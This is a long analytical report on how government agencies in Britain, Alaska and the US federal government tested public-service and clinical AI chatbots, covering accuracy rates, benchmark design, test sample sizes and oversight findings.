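Partial answers can also do harm. A resident who learns about the 30-day limit but not the hospital exception may give up a permit she could have renewed. Someone who gets two of three necessary steps still has the links to find the third. Both answers get the same mark, so an agency that wants to know the risk to the public would need to grade failures by their consequences.

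An average across all topics can also hide low accuracy on one of them. If a fifth of the questions were about tax and the assistant answered 80% of those correctly, it could still average 90% by answering 92.5% of the rest correctly. GDS has not published scores by topic.

### How general models answer GOV.UK questions

GDS says that its assistant scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but does not name them or give their scores. In the closest public comparison, the Open Data Institute, a British research organization, worked with American partners to test 11 general models, but not GOV.UK Chat.

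For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, the researchers had a model write 22,066 questions and reference answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, imitating the way people ask for help on online forums. The models under test answered without searching the web. A small judge model then split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the facts in the reference answer. If *P* is the share of claims that the reference supports, and *R* is the number of supported claims divided by the number of reference facts, with a maximum of 1, the score is

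$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the reference contains four facts and a model's ten claims include all four, the model gets *P* = 0.4, *R* = 1 and a score of 0.57. The formula is meant to penalize both omissions and padding.

When the models were given no example answers first, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average, 0.87, and Kimi K2 the lowest, 0.75. Nine of the 11 models had a median above 0.9. Averages were lower because some answers were very poor. GPT-5.2, for instance, had a median of 0.96 and an average of 0.81.

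No model declined to answer more than 1.4% of questions, while GOV.UK Chat leaves about 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. Leaving a question unanswered can be better than giving a confident false answer, because the user then knows to look elsewhere.

The scores may be too high. Claude Haiku's answers contained, on average, almost 17 more claims than the reference answers. To give an average score of 0.87, the judge must have accepted at least 77% of the model's claims as supported by the much shorter reference answers. Either the model repeated itself a lot or the judge was lenient. However, the researchers checked samples of 100 outputs by hand and found that the judge's scores agreed well with human marks.

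These scores cannot confirm GDS's claim, because the benchmark gives partial credit. An answer with nine of ten necessary facts and no errors would score 0.95 on the benchmark, but GDS's assessors would mark it as inaccurate. The models in the study are also no longer the newest. GDS could settle the question by testing its own assistant and current consumer tools on the same questions and publishing the results.

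### Release and the first outside tests

The Government Digital Service (GDS) planned to release the assistant in the app first and on the website later, according to its *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025). GDS opened it to app users on March 26, 2026, without any publicity, and announced the launch on May 14. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in those seven weeks. They were a little over 1% of the app's 563,000 registered users, a total given in Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). Delaying the announcement gave GDS a last stage of testing with real users and limited exposure.

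GDS said performance had matched the recent pilot but did not publish new scores. At the pilot's rates, the 15,000 questions would have produced about 1,300 inaccurate or incomplete answers, or 27 a day. Users asked most about tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which works on behalf of taxpayers with low incomes, tried the assistant that May. It asked the assistant a series of common tax questions and published three of the answers in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). One of the three was a good answer to whether £5,000 in bank interest meant filing a tax return. The assistant gave the correct £10,000 threshold for savings income and mentioned other factors that could still require a return.

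The second answer was wrong. LITRG asked whether someone who gave a house to their sister would owe capital gains tax, and the assistant said they would not. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax even without being paid. Most gifts between spouses are not treated this way, and the model may have wrongly applied the rule for spouses to a sister, but LITRG did not trace the cause.

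The third answer was misleading. A person with a pension of £33,000 asked about repaying a winter fuel payment, a benefit for older people, and the assistant began with an unconditional "No". Repayment depends on whether total taxable income exceeds £35,000, so another £3,000 from savings or rent would change the answer. The assistant then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right page, but a reader who stopped after the first line would have been falsely reassured. Testers can check for this fault by including questions that leave out a decisive fact and failing any answer that starts with an unconditional yes or no.

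LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax seemed to be below 90%, but stressed that its sample was small and did not publish a count. The result is compatible with GDS's average, but it is still a warning because tax was one of the most popular subjects and GDS had specialist markers for it from the start of the 2024 trial. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, notes in *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) that the assistant does not draw on HMRC's manuals, the tax authority's detailed technical guidance, and therefore doubts that it suits more complex questions.

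In August 2026, the Government Digital Service was still calling the assistant experimental. Its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three opening screens, one of which warns that AI can make mistakes and urges people to check the sources. It gives no newer figures on use or accuracy, but it reports that users found the assistant more capable than they expected from a government chatbot. That impression may make them less inclined to check.

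### Independence and cost

GDS itself produced most of the evidence for its assistant's quality. It had the questions written, organized the marking and chose which totals to publish. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that Anthropic, which supplies the model, also helped with the guardrails and the red teaming. She mentioned "independent evaluation" but did not say who carried it out or what they found.

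GDS has good reason to keep its test questions private, but it could publish some of them. The Open Data Institute did this with its benchmark, releasing three sets of questions and keeping a fourth private. GDS could also release a sample of the answers it has marked, with personal details removed, so that outside experts could check the marking.

The long development also cost money, and few cities could afford a program like this. Nearly three years passed between the prototype and the official launch, and the work required data scientists, engineers, designers and specialists from several departments. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2026), the government put spending on the GOV.UK app and related modernization at about £6.2 million for 2025–26, but gave no separate figure for the assistant.

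The most useful finding, that the GPT-3.5 assistant was not accurate enough for the public, came within about six months of the first prototype and probably cost little. GDS learned this from expert-written questions, a red team and a limited group of users. A city could probably afford testing on that scale. Most of the later time and money went into improving the assistant rather than finding out whether it was good enough.

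Delay has a drawback, because people do not wait for an official tool. GDS cites a survey in which 54% of UK adults said they use AI tools, and many of them presumably ask about tax and benefits. If consumer assistants are less accurate than GOV.UK Chat on these subjects, as GDS claims, launching it would do some good even at 90% accuracy. The government also hopes it will reduce the load on telephone lines. DSIT says that some call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and that the assistant could deal with up to half of the questions. If it gave 50,000 answers a day at 90% accuracy, 5,000 would be inaccurate.

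Whether that would be worse than the present service depends on how often helpline staff make mistakes. In its transparency record, DSIT wrote that there was "no comparable legacy process", although it expects the assistant to take over questions that people now ask by phone. GDS could still test the staff and the assistant on the same questions.

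## The Alaska court system's probate assistant

Stacey Marz, the Alaska Court System's administrative director, hoped to offer people settling a relative's estate an assistant similar to the court's family law helpline, at low cost, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026). Helpline callers describe their situation to a court employee, called a facilitator, who gives them free guidance. The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) opened to the public in January 2026, about a year late and with a more modest aim.

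AVA covers probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. A user might ask how to put their late mother's car in their own name, or what a personal representative (the person the court authorizes to settle the estate) has to do. AVA explains the procedure, suggests forms and links to the court's self-help pages. It does not cover other types of cases or other states' laws.

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that helps courts improve their services, provided advice and the first grant for the assistant. LawDroid, a legal technology company founded by the lawyer Tom Martin, developed the software. The court supplied the content and the staff to check it.

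AVA uses retrieval-augmented generation with specially prepared material instead of the court's web pages. *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, the Canadian Cyberjustice Laboratory's summary of an NCSC webinar, explains that staff turned official material into question-and-answer pairs. Lawyers can vet these pairs line by line, but someone has to update them by hand. If Alaska changes a page and nobody changes the matching pair, AVA could keep giving the old rule. By contrast, Beagle+, a similar legal assistant in British Columbia, rereads its source pages every night.

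### From three months to more than fifteen

On February 12, 2025, Alaska's chief justice told the legislature that the court would "soon" launch the chatbot (Carney (2025), in *State of the Judiciary Address*). The same day, Runyon (2025), in *Chatbots for justice*, reported that AVA was in its final testing phase. The launch was still eleven months away. The court had not chosen a model and was comparing OpenAI's GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for accuracy and tone. After this phase, the team would have had to test the finished assistant again with the chosen model.

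Aubrie Souza, an NCSC consultant on the project, told NBC that AVA was supposed to take three months and had taken "well over a year and three months". She attributed the delay to the due diligence needed to get it right. Marz called the work "so very labor-intensive".

Runyon's March follow-up, also titled *Chatbots for justice* (2025), lists the court's team as the court administrator, the chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three staff attorneys, and says that a first project often takes about 30% of each member's time. If that held for fifteen months, AVA took roughly two person-years of staff time. Running the model costs almost nothing by comparison, since Martin told NBC that under one setup, 20 questions cost about 11 cents.

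### How 91 questions became 16

The team began with 91 questions that court users might ask. According to the episode page of Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, team members put each question to AVA, recorded the answer and judged how accurate and clear it was. LawDroid then refined the system, and they repeated the process over several rounds. The staff attorneys took part in the testing, so people who knew probate law assessed at least some of the answers. New York City has not shown that its chatbot had a comparable expert review.

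NBC confirms that the team later cut the list to 16. Jeannie Sato, the court's director of access to justice services, said the full test took too long to run and evaluate, given the stakes and the need for human review. At Martin's price, all 91 answers would have cost about 50 cents. But if a lawyer needed ten minutes to check each answer, one round would take about 15 hours, compared with less than three hours for the shorter list.

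According to Sato, the 16 questions included some that AVA had got wrong, some complicated ones, and some basic ones that she expected people to ask often. The set is reasonable for rerunning after every change, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often AVA is wrong, because the mix does not match what the public will ask.

The podcast's website posted both lists. The short list has 16 questions rather than the 15 given on the podcast page, and the long list has 89 rather than 91, including a few repeats. The long version of Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) is much closer to what a court should expect from the public. It includes questions about whether an estate can lease out a fishing permit and what happens to "BBNC stock" (shares in the Bristol Bay Native Corporation). Many entries have no capital letters or question marks. Some are about other problems, such as "My husband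 hits me" and "Can you represent me?"

Court Leader's short version of *AVA Test Questions* (2026) keeps a question about Native stock but drops the questions about fishing permits and a violent husband, and the request for representation. The last two cover predictable misuse. If a later model started offering to represent people, the 16 remaining questions would probably not reveal it.

### What a clean run on 16 questions would prove

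Suppose AVA answered all 16 questions correctly. By the sampling formula for an error-free test, its error rate could still be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/16}\approx 0.17.$$

That would be about one wrong answer in six. The shortcut 3/*n*, which is less exact for short lists, gives 19%. The table shows how much the team gave up by shortening the test.

| | 16 questions | 91 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest plausible error rate after a clean run | about 17% | about 3% |
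| Chance of a clean run if 10% of answers are wrong | 19% | under 0.01% |
| Chance of a clean run if 5% are wrong | 44% | 1% |
| Chance of a clean run if 1% are wrong | 85% | 40% |

These figures are valid only if the testers drew the questions at random from those the public would ask, and they didn't. The bias could go either way. Hard questions make a run without errors stronger evidence that AVA is reliable. But the developers had already seen AVA fail some of these questions and had refined its answers, so success on them is weaker evidence of how it would do on questions they had not seen. Two of the 16 questions are also nearly the same, one asking which bills to pay first and the other which creditors.

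The shortness of the short list is less of a concern if the team also ran the full list on the version it released, as IMDA's advice would suggest. Alaska's several rounds on the full list presumably found many faults early. But the court has not said whether it repeated the full test after choosing a model, and it has not published a score from either list. No one has said that AVA ever answered all 16 questions on the short list correctly.

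### What the testing changed

AVA's best-known error came when testers asked where to get legal help and it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, although Alaska has no law school. Souza said the team had trouble with hallucinations whichever model it used, even though AVA was supposed to draw only on its own documents. Martin did extensive work to restrict AVA to the court's probate material.

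Neither posted list contains that question. The closest entry, on the long list, is "Should I get a lawyer?" The tester's question may have been one of the two missing from the posted copy, or the tester may have improvised it. If it was improvised, the team found its most memorable fault outside its test set, which is a good argument for letting testers improvise.

The 91 questions also exposed a less obvious fault in AVA, which sometimes inferred incorrect legal principles, according to both of the Cyberjustice Laboratory's webinar summaries. In response, the team had every reference vetted. The laboratory's second *AI as a Gateway to Justice* summary reports that this dramatically reduced hallucinations but gives no numbers. This claim warrants caution because the webinar took place almost a year before the launch, and vetted sources alone would not have prevented an error like the one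 New York's chatbot made about tips.

The team also removed most of the sympathy from AVA's answers. Early versions offered condolences, which people in the user tests disliked. Souza summed up their reaction as "tired of everybody in my life telling me that they're sorry". Only testing with people like the intended users reveals this fault, because a condolence isn't false and would pass a check for accuracy. The first question on the short list, "My mom died and I don't know what to do", is a natural way to check that the condolences have not come back with a new model.

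Martin told NBC that models differ in personality: some follow rules well, while others want to prove they are "the smartest guy in the room". For a court, this affects accuracy as well as tone, because a model of the second kind may be more likely to go beyond the documents it is given.

If someone asks "Do I need to go to court?", AVA asks for details such as the value of the estate before it answers. This should prevent some overconfident replies like those GOV.UK Chat gave on tax, but it makes testing harder. A tester has to make up the user's replies, and AVA may handle a small estate correctly and a large one badly. Nearly all the entries on the posted lists are single questions, with no script for what the user says next.

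The largest change was to the team's original goal, which Marz said was to replicate what the human facilitators share with people. She said the team was "not confident that the bots can work in that fashion" because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete, though she thought newer models might change that. The court has not published a comparison of AVA's answers with those of its facilitators, so it is hard to say how far short AVA fell.

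### Complete accuracy or a release with warnings

Marz told NBC that for AVA, "we need to be 100% accurate", because a person who acts on a wrong or incomplete answer could seriously harm themselves, their family or the estate. On other technology projects, she said, she jokes with her staff that they can't expect perfection, and she is happy to release a basic version and improve it later.

No test could have shown that AVA met this standard. To support even a claim that its error rate was below 0.1%, the team would have needed about 3,000 questions answered without a mistake, which would have taken 500 hours to mark at ten minutes each. Beagle+ went through a similar process, and legal experts reviewed more than 5,300 of its conversations. Its reported accuracy rose from 70% with its first model to 99%, which still leaves one wrong answer in a hundred.

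The court had to accept some errors in order to launch the assistant. *When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026) reports that Alaska included cautionary language even after careful testing, because no system can guarantee a perfect answer every time. This is a sensible decision, but it means that "100% accurate" describes an aspiration, and the court has never said what error rate it was willing to accept.

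NBC described a project plagued by false starts, while Souza saw the extra year as necessary care. The case for waiting is fairly strong. Until the launch, people with an estate to settle could still use the court's web pages and forms, so the delay left them no worse off, whereas a false answer could have cost them money or property. In New York, the public was the first to encounter the errors. However, some Alaskans probably asked a general chatbot during the delay, and the speakers in Butler's account warn that such tools can miss steps that a particular court requires.

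The testing had no stopping rule. A pass mark would have let the team show that AVA was not ready in February 2025 and was ready in January 2026. Marz's remarks suggest that better answers and lower expectations both contributed to the eventual launch, but without a pass mark an outsider can't tell how much each contributed.

### Warnings and monitoring since the launch

Users must read and agree to some information before asking their first question. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* warns that AVA may make mistakes and tells people to check each answer against the court pages it links to. It also tells them not to enter personal or financial information, and not to expect legal advice or a prediction about their case.

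Checking AVA's links is a better safeguard than checking links was in New York, where the chatbot often gave none. A user who reads the whole linked page can catch an invented fact or an outdated rule, and perhaps a missing step. Checking helps less when AVA links to the wrong page, because someone new to probate may not realize that a different procedure applies.

The FAQ also states that AVA provides information only from the court's web pages. The team designed it that way, but earlier versions broke this rule with every model the team tried. Without published test results, users cannot know how reliably the current version follows it, and the FAQ's unqualified assurance may make them less inclined to check.

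Model changes are the main risk from now on. Martin expects to check the assistant regularly and to update the prompts or the model as vendors release new models and retire others. The 16 questions are few enough to run every time, but if a new model got one answer in twenty wrong, they would miss the problem 44% of the time. The full list would miss it about 1% of the time and take perhaps twelve more hours of work, which seems worthwhile when the model changes.

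The court also keeps transcripts of the questions and answers, which it may review to improve AVA. At the time of the webinars, the developers planned to use LangFuse, a monitoring tool, to track accuracy and flag inconsistent answers automatically. In a follow-up, Runyon advises courts to have people check a regular sample of answers and examine high-risk conversations more closely. Alaska could use the transcripts to do this with real questions, which would avoid the bias of a hand-picked list.

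The court does not appear to have released any figures on AVA's use or accuracy. The chief justice did not mention the assistant in her annual speech a few weeks after the launch (Carney (2026), in *State of the Judiciary Address*). The court was still offering it in May 2026 on its self-help page, Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*. The court says in its FAQ that it may work with outside organizations to audit the answers and publish a report.

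## The Department of Veterans Affairs' chat tools for clinical staff

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a health system for more than 9 million veterans, provides chat tools for doctors, nurses and other staff. Unlike the assistants in New York, Britain and Alaska, these tools don't answer the public directly, so a trained person can check an answer before it affects a patient. VA relied heavily on that check when it gave clinicians two general-purpose chat tools and approved both for use with patient information. It did not apply the safeguards it required for a dedicated note-writing tool.

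VA's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), began a review in October 2025 and published one finding early because it concerned patient safety. In January, OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), VA's health care system, had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. OIG published its full findings on June 11 in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

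### Two routes to the same note

Ambient AI Scribe listens to a patient's visit and drafts a note for the medical record. VA GPT, which VA built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat are general-purpose chatbots. A clinician can paste in clinical information, such as a visit transcript, ask for a note, and copy the result into the record. All three tools can produce the same kind of note from the same visit, but VA classed only the scribe as high-impact, the OMB category for which testing is mandatory.

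| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Built for | Drafting clinical notes | General office work |
| What staff used it for | Drafting clinical notes | Many tasks, including drafting clinical notes |
| VA's classification | High-impact | Not high-impact |
| Testing and impact assessment before deployment | Required | Not required |
| Monitoring for harmful effects | Required | Not required |

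VA applied the high-impact label to more than half of the uses in its 2025 inventory, but not to the chat tools. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* notes that VA listed no uses that it had presumed to be high-impact and then ruled out. Apparently VA treated the chat tools as ordinary office software and never presumed them to be high-impact.

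That was a mistake because OMB's categories apply to individual uses, and a chat tool that drafts both emails and clinical notes has at least two. Clinical use was also a clearly predictable misuse, since any competent tester would expect clinicians to try a chat tool on patient records once the department had approved it for patient information.

"Misuse" is a harsh word for what the staff did, because VA had encouraged clinical use. One VA AI leader told OIG that the tools were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions", but VA also held training sessions on generative AI in health care and shared instructions for using VA GPT in clinical documentation. Its guidance on appropriate clinical use was still a draft.

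### How VA tested AI scribes

VA knew how to test this kind of product. Researchers used the AI Tech Sprint, a competition VA launched in 2023, to compare 11 AI scribes with three human note-writers on five acted cases. Two cases had speakers with non-English accents, one had background noise, and one had a speaker wearing a medical mask. The AI notes scored lower than the human notes in all five, according to Federal Practitioner, a publication for federal clinicians. The widest gap was on a case of back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes scored 20.3. The researchers' contracts barred them from reporting results for individual vendors, so outsiders cannot tell how the products that VA later bought had performed.

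VA tested two scribes again in February 2025. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day "stress test" at VHA's simulation center. Sixteen specialists examined actors playing patients while both products, unnamed in the paper, recorded every visit. Some scenarios included an interpreter, a family member or a noisy interruption.

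The specialists gave the notes an average of 36.2 out of 50, and 3.5 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination. Some notes included invented examination findings, and one listed a patient's allergies as "none" when nobody had asked about them. Neurologists also complained that the scribes turned tentative diagnoses into definite ones, a fault that a simple check for invented facts might miss. The tools may score somewhat higher in routine work, because the scenarios were deliberately hard and the specialists were new to the tools.

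VA continued the project despite these results. It chose Abridge and Knowtex, two companies from the competition, which then had to clear further hurdles before deployment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech*. VA began with a limited number of hospitals. In GovCIO Media's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities*, Worthington, then VA's AI chief, described structured pilots as a way to decide what to buy and deploy more widely.

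By September 2026, Abridge was operating in more than 75 VA medical centers. In *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*, Pennic (2026) reports that the company had won a place on a five-year contract with a $775.72 million ceiling shared by all the competing vendors. VA planned to expand the scribe gradually, according to Robles (2026) in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*. Pennic also calls the pilot successful, but his account draws on the vendor's announcement and gives no error rate.

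The high-impact label gave VA a reason to look for faults and keep monitoring, but it did not guarantee a good score, and M-25-21 does not require one. No comparable process applied when a clinician pasted a transcript into VA GPT.

### What the shared prompts show

VA could not measure how much its staff used the chat tools for clinical work. The best evidence VA OIG found was an app where staff shared prompts. OIG judged 79 of the app's 135 prompts to be clinical. Of these, 56 (about seven in ten) were for writing clinical notes, which is much the same job the scribe does. Another 17 were for summarizing a patient's care, and the remaining 6 were for other tasks.

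The 56 shared prompts are enough to show what a tester should have covered, because people do not usually write, save and share a prompt for clinical notes unless they or their colleagues expect to use it. But they do not show how often each prompt is used, and one might produce a thousand notes a week while another might never have produced any.

Clinical prompts made up 79 of the 135 in the collection (59%), but the clinical share of all use may have been different. Staff probably share prompts that took some effort to write, rather than requests like "make this email shorter", which would make the clinical share look too large. But doctors who type "write this up as a note" after each appointment also have little reason to upload that prompt, which would make the share look too small. A few enthusiasts may also have supplied most of the collection.

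OIG also counted users of two VA discussion sites about AI on Microsoft Teams. Over 90 days, one had 10,997 active users and the other 4,835. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) corrects reports by some outlets that more than 15,000 staff were using the chatbots. That figure apparently came from adding the two numbers, which counts anyone active on both sites twice. It also covers only people in discussion groups, some of whom may never have treated a patient.

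VA built VA GPT itself, so if privacy rules allow, it could presumably have clinicians sort a random sample of prompts to estimate what share are clinical. Sorting 400 prompts would give an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points, and the clinicians could also learn which tasks to test first.

### What the cited error rates mean

OIG had no error rates for VA's own tools, so it illustrated the risk with a study of another system, which found a hallucination rate of 1.5% and an omission rate of 3.5%. Both rates are per sentence, which partly explains why they look small.

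Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, examined 450 notes based mainly on transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They tested 18 setups with 25 notes each, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. A hallucination was a sentence in the note that the transcript didn't support, and an omission was a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

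| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per note, on average | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The last row is the number of major errors divided by the 450 notes. The two kinds add up to about four major errors for every five notes. If some notes contained several, the share of notes with at least one would be lower than four in five, but still far above 1.5%.

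The researchers calculated the 3.5% omission rate as a share of every sentence in the transcripts, including any greetings and small talk, although OIG's wording could suggest a share of only the relevant sentences. If only a quarter of the sentences were clinically relevant, the model left out about 14% of the relevant ones.

The most useful result for VA is that the number of errors depended heavily on the prompt. Asgari and colleagues compared several prompts on sets of 25 notes. An early structured prompt produced 4 major hallucinations and 24 major omissions. A revised version with more detailed instructions on style and missing information reduced these to 1 and 10. A third approach, in which the model listed facts before writing the note, produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions.

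A clinician could hardly have predicted this from reading the prompts. Extracting the facts first sounds careful, and the early prompt told the model that every decision was "life or death", a warning the better version dropped. VA staff were writing and sharing prompts of this kind, and VA offered general tips but did not evaluate any of the prompts. An untested prompt from a colleague could easily be worse than the one a clinician already had.

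None of these numbers can serve as an estimate for VA. The study tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on acted consultations. Current models may do better, but real consultations may be messier. All the study's researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company that has its own note-writing product. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, and OIG's figure is at the very bottom of that range.

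Notes written by people also contain errors. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per note. In their own comparison, clinicians hallucinated slightly more than the model but omitted less. To learn whether VA GPT made records worse, VA would therefore need to measure errors in the notes its staff write unaided as well as VA GPT's errors.

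The study does show that a modest test can find serious faults. At the study's average error rates, a reviewer who checked 25 notes would expect to find about five major hallucinations and 16 major omissions. Asgari and colleagues paid volunteer doctors £5 per note reviewed. VA's physicians would cost more, but reviewing 25 notes is still a small job for a department with 170 medical centers.

### The search-engine argument

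VA's AI leaders told OIG that the chat tools were like search engines, and they emphasized each user's responsibility. The comparison has some appeal because hospitals do not formally test a search engine before doctors use it, but expect doctors to judge the results. After the January warning, a VA official similarly told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians used AI only as a support tool and that staff always made the decisions about care.

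OIG called the analogy flawed. A search engine finds links to existing pages, while a chat tool combines and transforms its sources into new text, such as a visit note made from a transcript. The comparison did not even hold in the literal sense, because neither tool could search the web at the time of the review. (VHA has since reported that Copilot Chat can.)

The difference affects how well a user can check the output. A doctor who follows a link reads the source. With a draft note, the doctor can spot an invented symptom fairly easily, but can notice a missing one only by remembering it or going back through the transcript. Checking the transcript uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently.

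Clinicians' review of drafts is still useful, especially when they were present at the visit being described. It is probably less effective for summaries of records that other people wrote. Nobody seems to know how many errors clinicians miss. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, said there was no research on the edited note that ends up in a patient's record. VA could measure the miss rate by planting errors in some drafts.

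The best argument against VA's position is that it classed the scribe as high-impact even though clinicians are supposed to review the scribe's drafts too. If review by a clinician makes testing unnecessary for a note from VA GPT, it should do the same for a note from the scribe.

OIG's inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts and other evidence for this review. They decided that this use was not high-impact because their teams do not use AI as the principal basis for decisions, which is close to VA's defence. But VA had not given its clinicians evaluated prompts, while the inspectors used standardized prompts that had been peer reviewed and evaluated, and then checked the output against the original material.

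### The appeal to lighter oversight

Federal policy also partly supported the leaders' position. One told OIG that the guidance was to "minimize unnecessary levels of bureaucratic oversight" and to push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level. M-25-21 does tell agencies to remove unnecessary requirements that hold back innovation. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* connects the missing safeguards to this wider push.

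The same memo requires risk management in proportion to the expected risks, and OIG concluded that the leaders had neglected this requirement. It cautiously recommended that VHA evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to the chat tools, but did not say that VA had broken the rules. A firmer verdict is difficult because OMB does not define the phrase "principal basis", so VA can always reply that the clinician makes the decision.

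Deploying tools quickly has value in an overworked health system. In GovCIO Media's *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care*, Kimberly McManus, VA's acting chief AI officer, said that some employees had saved up to six hours a week with general-purpose AI tools. She also argued that "there is risk of not deploying technology". If clinicians spend those hours with patients, a long delay could itself do harm.

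The leaders told OIG that they had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. They were right that nobody can test every prompt a clinician might type, but they could have tested the common ones. Running ten popular note-writing prompts on 25 transcripts each would produce 250 notes to check, just over half the number in the Asgari study. VA could then have recommended the best prompts and warned staff about the worst, without taking the tools away from anyone.

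### Why the incident reports prove little

VHA staff report medical errors and near misses through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which VHA shares with the Defense Health Agency. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. VA OIG searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

Harm may have gone undetected among these 180,000 chances for it, because the form had no category for AI. A safety manager files a report according to what happened to the patient, and may not know or record that a chat tool contributed. For example, VA GPT might write "no known allergies" in a note when nobody asked the patient. If another doctor relied on that note and prescribed penicillin to an allergic patient, the report would probably describe a medication error. VA also cannot search for such cases later, because it has no way to identify which records staff created with AI.

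OIG's search could find a case only if someone noticed the error, reported it, traced it to a chat tool and wrote that down. The last two steps may hardly ever happen. If 500 reports in a year stemmed from AI-drafted notes, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning AI, the search would have about a 61% chance of finding none of them.

The empty result suggests, if anything, that staff are not in the habit of recording AI use in their reports. VA uses AI widely, so at least a passing mention should otherwise have appeared in some of those 180,000 reports. The result does not show that anyone was harmed, and OIG did not identify an injured patient.

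VHA's National Center for Patient Safety had seen the problem and in 2025 asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the form's list of causes, but no formal decision followed. The offices that introduced the chat tools had not coordinated with the center. The center's AI lead told OIG that those offices should have involved patient safety staff "even for awareness", and could recall only one meeting about AI with VHA's Digital Health Office. These offices were small, and VHA's National AI Institute had just three staff, according to VA OIG's January memo.

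### VA's plan and the April 2027 deadline

VA began to respond before the full report came out. After the January warning, it added the patient safety center to an AI assessment subcommittee. The center planned to work with the Defense Health Agency on an AI category for the next version of the reporting form, and to teach staff to recognize incidents involving AI. It also supplied safety information for the support materials of upcoming AI products.

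In May 2026, John Bartrum, the under secretary for health, agreed in principle to define which clinical uses of the chat tools are allowed. He agreed outright to evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should extend to the chat tools and to make AI risks part of patient safety monitoring. VHA set April 2027 as the target date for all three.

The promised guidance is supposed to cover performance assessments before deployment, impact assessments, continued monitoring and training for each type of clinical use. That would bring VA close to applying OMB's minimum practices to the chat tools, whether or not it changes their label. The plan does not set a minimum accuracy for the tools.

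It also promises penalties for inappropriate use, which could work against better incident reporting by giving staff a reason not to mention that a chat tool wrote a faulty note. The Joint Commission, which accredits VA's hospitals, recommends voluntary, blinded reporting of AI incidents. VA would probably need a similar system for the penalties to do more good than harm.

VA OIG listed all three recommendations as open in June 2026. Some of the people responsible have changed. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that follows federal agencies, reports that VA's chief technology and AI officer announced his departure in March and that Bartrum resigned effective July 6. McManus, the acting AI chief, co-wrote a 2023 VA position paper whose call for "clear guidance and guardrails" OIG cites. She has said that VA will soon introduce more AI tools, so clinicians may receive some before the guidance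 is ready.

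## Federal testing of Grok and its use on a nutrition website

VA had to decide for itself which of its chat tools to test. The General Services Administration (GSA) tries to spare agencies some of that work by centrally testing language models for USAi, a platform where federal staff can use models from several companies. GSA tested Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In September 2025 it agreed to let agencies buy Grok for 42 cents. Safety concerns kept Grok off USAi, but in February 2026 a government nutrition website directed the public to it.

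### How GSA evaluates a model for USAi

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 as a free "evaluation suite", where staff could chat with models, generate code and summarize documents before their agency bought anything. It grew out of GSAi, a chatbot that GSA had given its own employees that March.

A model goes through three evaluations before it joins the platform, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says*. The first checks safety, such as whether the model produces hate speech, the second measures how well it answers questions, and the third is red teaming. In FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, says testers run the model with no system prompt, then a normal one, and then a "negative" one, which presumably pushes the model toward bad behavior.

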